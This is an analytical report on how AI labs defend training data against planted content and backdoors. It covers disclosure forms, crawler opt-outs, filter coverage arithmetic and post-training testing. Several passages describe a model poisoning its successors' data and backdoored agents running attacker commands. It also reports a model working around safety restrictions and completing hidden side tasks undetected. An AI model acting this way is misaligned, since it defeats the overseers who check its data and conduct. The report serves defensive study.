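A company may have controls that it does not describe. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports on a leaked spreadsheet, apparently from the data vendor Surge AI, that listed the websites contractors should use or avoid when helping to train Claude. Anthropic's description of its work with contractors does not mention this check on sources. The spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed it out.

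OpenAI's answers also show that many other organisations supply its data. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl. It has also obtained private datasets from third parties that it does not name. Vendors and "experienced professionals" create examples of office work. The synthetic data come from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised models, some of them made by unnamed third parties. Each supplier has its own controls, which the form does not describe.

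Planted claims often survive rewriting by a model, so a claim planted on the web could end up in a synthetic document that no longer resembles its source. A filter based on where documents come from would then trace that document only to the lab's own model.

OpenAI lists "document-hosting and sharing services" and "community and general-interest sites" among the sites that matter most to its crawl. Outsiders can often post on both kinds of site. OpenAI doesn't name individual sites, so readers can't check which ones have moderators or accept posts without an account.

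### How recent the data are

The dates in these documents suggest that the delay for web content is near the short end of the earlier estimates. OpenAI's crawl data run to about May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's knowledge ends in June 2026, and it published the model's card on 1 September. A page that went online in early spring and got past the filters could therefore have been in the training data of a model released at the end of summer.

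Some of GPT-6 Astra's data were even newer. OpenAI gives 6 August, four weeks before release, as the latest collection date. It does not say what it collected then, but the crawl had ended months earlier, so vendor work or user conversations are more likely than web pages. That would fit the short delays estimated for those two routes.

The crawl period begins in March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. OpenAI does not explain the date. The oldest pages presumably come from copies someone else made, so text that disappeared from the live web long ago could still be in use.

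### What crawler rules can stop

Robots.txt lets site owners refuse to let crawlers copy their work. It does little against planted content, because someone who wants a page in training data will not block the crawler. If newspapers opt out more often than propaganda sites do, unreliable text could make up a larger share of the corpus. Deals with publishers may offset some of this, and OpenAI says its partnerships can include access to non-public archives.

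OpenAI may still remove some planted text when it applies websites' opt-outs. The company says it takes steps to apply opt-outs, including those addressed to GPTBot, to the public web datasets it uses, where it has the relevant signals. If a news site allows Common Crawl but blocks GPTBot, a comment planted under one of its articles could enter Common Crawl's archive and then be removed when OpenAI applies the site's rules. Graf and colleagues' estimate for web comments does not account for this filtering.

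OpenAI uses the US Trade Representative's list of "notorious markets" as a signal when deciding which sites to exclude for repeated copyright infringement. Because the list targets piracy, it can miss a site that publishes false medical advice for years without infringing copyright. It is also unlikely to include a site set up last month to plant content. A list of sites banned for propaganda, like the one TildeOpen's developers used, is better suited to excluding planted content, though it also misses new sites.

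### What filters and spot checks would catch

Anthropic's February risk report gives the fullest description of a check on poisoned data, for the case where Claude itself does the poisoning. Labs use models to write and edit training data, so a model with bad aims could try to pass them on to its successors. Anthropic reasons that the model would have to plant enough data to change the next model, make each example subtle enough not to reveal the plan, and keep the total amount of suspicious data small enough not to prompt an investigation.

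Anthropic runs a limited set of automatic filters on its training data and regularly has people read samples. It expects to catch most attempts to put extremely harmful data into fine-tuning, and attempts to put large amounts of suspicious data into either pretraining or fine-tuning, but it says this is not enough to rule out the risk. The checks should work much the same way whoever wrote the text, so they constrain outsiders too.

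A small amount of planted pretraining data falls outside both of those expectations. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested needed 250 documents. Manual checks would be unlikely to find so few in a web corpus, as a rough calculation shows. If N documents include k planted ones and reviewers read m of them at random, the chance that they see at least one planted document is approximately

1 − (1 − m/N)^k

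The web portion of Olmo 3's final mix has 3.15 billion documents. If 250 of them were planted, reviewers who read a million documents would have about an 8 percent chance of seeing even one, and they would still have to recognise it. Fine-tuning data are far easier to check. If 90 examples in a set of 100,000 were planted, reviewers who read only 1,000 would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing at least one. A lab can improve these odds by having people read documents that a program has marked as odd, but they would then miss any planted document the program didn't mark.

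Planted documents can also get through because filters cover only part of the data. If filters cover a share c of the data and catch a share d of the planted documents within it, the share that gets through is 1 − cd. With illustrative values of 80 percent for c and 90 percent for d, 28 percent would get through, and a perfect filter with the same coverage would still miss 20 percent. The effect depends on which data Anthropic leaves unfiltered. Skipping a licensed archive of old books would be much safer than skipping recent web pages, but Anthropic's published description doesn't specify what it skips.

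Anthropic also argues that subtle poisoning would be unlikely to outweigh ordinary training on clean data. It is referring to research on "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. The argument is plausible for poisoning meant to cause general bad behavior, since most clean data trains the model against it. It is much weaker for simple backdoors, because extra clean text did little to reduce their effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

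There is some evidence that one of Anthropic's data controls has failed. Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review noted that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data. Planted documents are harder to exclude than evaluations, because a lab chooses or writes its evaluations but has no list of planted documents. Leaked evaluations also weaken later checks, because a model that has trained on a test may pass it without being any safer.

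Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low", a category that seems to include backdoors planted through training data. The report's contents list shows the next section starting on the same page as this claim, so the argument takes up a page at most, compared with about 12 pages on whether severe misalignment might have arisen unnoticed. A short argument can be sound, but it leaves little room for measurements of how well the controls work.

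### What disclosure laws add

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is meant to make training data more transparent and help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, dated 24 July 2025, sets out the form the summary must take.

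The form does give defenders useful facts. A provider must say whether it used crawlers, private datasets, synthetic data and users' conversations, and must name its crawlers. OpenAI's answers show that GPT-6 Astra's training data included text from Common Crawl, so the measurements of what that archive captures apply to at least one leading commercial model. OpenAI also confirms that it may have used conversations from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings.

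But the form was designed mainly around rights, so its questions about processing cover opt-outs from copying and the removal of illegal content. They could miss a false claim about a company, which may be neither a breach of copyright nor obviously illegal. The form ends with an optional box for other information about data processing, where a provider could describe its defences against poisoning, but OpenAI wrote "N/A" there.

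The answers can also be too broad to use. OpenAI ticked the highest range for text, more than 10 trillion tokens, which would be correct for a corpus of either 11 trillion or 100 trillion. It described types of site under the heading for the most relevant domain names. A reader couldn't use these answers to estimate the share of planted text or to check whether a known propaganda site was important to the crawl.

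According to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, similarly asks developers for the sources and owners of their datasets and the number and types of data points, among other things. In January 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had answered in general terms, keeping close to the law's phrase "high-level summary" and leaving out details of particular datasets that companies regard as commercially sensitive.

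Johnston complains that Anthropic's disclosure appears to be entirely machine-written, and sees this as a sign that the company does not take the law seriously. The evidence is stylistic, including many headings and bullet points with bold labels, and style is an unreliable guide to authorship. For someone assessing the risk of poisoning, the disclosure's lack of detail matters more than who or what wrote it.

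Companies also reuse their wording from one model to the next. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and the later GPT-6 Astra give the same account of quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, describes data cleaning in nearly the same words as the September card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found "no meaningful differences" in the training section of the November card. The methods may have stayed the same, but a lab could also publish the same sentences after weakening its filters or greatly improving them.

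### Looking for planted behaviour after training

A lab that misses planted text in its data can still look for the effect by testing the finished model. But Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted by NDTV, that it expects backdoors produced by deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

Testing is difficult because testers do not know the trigger. Some backdoors occasionally activate without it, though. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents ran the attacker's command in up to 0.06 percent of tries without the trigger. At that highest rate, testers would need about 5,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing the command once. A large lab can run that many, but it would also have to notice one bad command among thousands of harmless ones, and some of the poisoned agents activated less often or never without the trigger.

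Monitoring a model in use gives a lab many more chances to catch a backdoor than testing does, and real users may supply a trigger that testers never thought of. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it checked. Monitoring can therefore pick up rare behaviour, though none of these cases involved a planted backdoor. Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which the company considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

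A lab also sees less of what happens on its customers' systems. In its February report, Anthropic said it had seen no successful attack in which an adversary planted a backdoor to influence a government's decisions, and it thought one unlikely to succeed. But it knew little about how governments used its models, which made realistic tests hard to build, so it could not be confident of catching such a backdoor before release.

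Passing a test therefore provides only limited reassurance. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests in general, stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Backdoors are an extreme case of this problem, because whoever plants one can choose a setting that nobody is likely to test.

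Anthropic expects two newer methods to help. Model diffing compares the internals of two models to find what changed between them. It works best when one of the two models is clean, but if outsiders planted text in the pretraining corpus, every later version of the model has been exposed to it. Training data attribution traces a behaviour back to the training examples that contributed most to it, so someone must already have seen the model do something wrong. In the February report, Anthropic counts such future improvements as only a weak mitigating factor.

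Defenders have the advantage that they can go back and recheck their data and models, whereas a planter has to commit to a text before the lab collects it. According to The Decoder, the ability to recheck was one of Anthropic's reasons for publishing the 250-document result even though it might inspire attackers. If researchers later identify a campaign, a lab that has kept its corpus can search for the text, find out which models trained on it and test those models for the particular behaviour. This is much easier than searching for an unknown trigger. But it doesn't protect users in the meantime, and it requires the lab to keep good records of what each model was trained on.

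### Secrecy and outside checks

The security argument for keeping filters secret is that an attacker with a copy could test planted text against them and revise it until it passes. Developers of open corpora accept this risk. Someone trying to place content in a commercial model's training data has to guess what will pass, and may not learn whether the attempt worked until months later, if ever.

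Labs have commercial as well as security reasons for secrecy, and security may not be the main one. In a note to its sentence about automatic filters in the February report, Anthropic said it had removed some content to protect intellectual property. PYMNTS likewise describes the details missing from the California disclosures as competitively sensitive. These are legitimate business interests, but they are not evidence that publishing the details would help attackers.

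The only direct test of the security argument for keeping filters secret gives it little support. Graf and colleagues revised planted comments using feedback from an open pipeline, but the revised comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. Choosing better pages would have helped much more, but a planter can guess without seeing the code that a filter for English text removes pages in other languages. The test covered only one set of filters, and a filter designed to detect planted comments might be easier to evade once its rules were known.

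Other details deserve more protection. A planter with a list of websites that contractors are told to trust, like the one in the leaked spreadsheet, can see where a single successful insertion could reach the people who write a model's example answers. A planter who knew the limit on how many conversations a lab uses from one account could work out how many accounts to open. But a lab cannot count on secrecy, since the spreadsheet leaked through a vendor's carelessness.

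When filters are public, defenders can find faults that the developer missed. Researchers who rebuilt the public pipelines learned that a comment gets the same score as the article above it, and that fluent false text passes filters built to catch bad writing. The large labs may have fixed both problems, or they may not have noticed or looked for them. They describe their controls in little more than the terms "deduplication", "classification" and "quality filtering", which fit either possibility.

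An outside reviewer could settle such questions without publishing the filters, but only with enough access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the reviewers worked solely from the company's internal version of the report, and calls the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions, but a reviewer who sees only a company's account of its filters cannot tell how well they work.

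Claude had much better access when it reviewed the same assessment. The Next Web reports that the model could read internal Slack channels, documents and code, and that the review took 24 minutes. Claude called the assessment candid and largely faithful but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism. Claude also acknowledged its conflict of interest in reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. Still, its point about the failed exclusion mechanism suggests what a person with similar access might find. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, after Anthropic's announcement about independent evaluators.

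With that kind of access, an outside tester could add harmless, marked documents to a copy of a lab's raw data, have the lab run its usual filters and count how many documents remain. The copy would have to be kept out of training, or the test would plant content in a future model. The lab would publish the survival rate for each type of source and keep its rules private. A planter could use the rate to work out how many attempts to make, which is a real drawback. But planters can already make extra attempts to be safe, since web comments and repositories cost almost nothing, whereas customers and regulators currently have no way to compare labs' defences.
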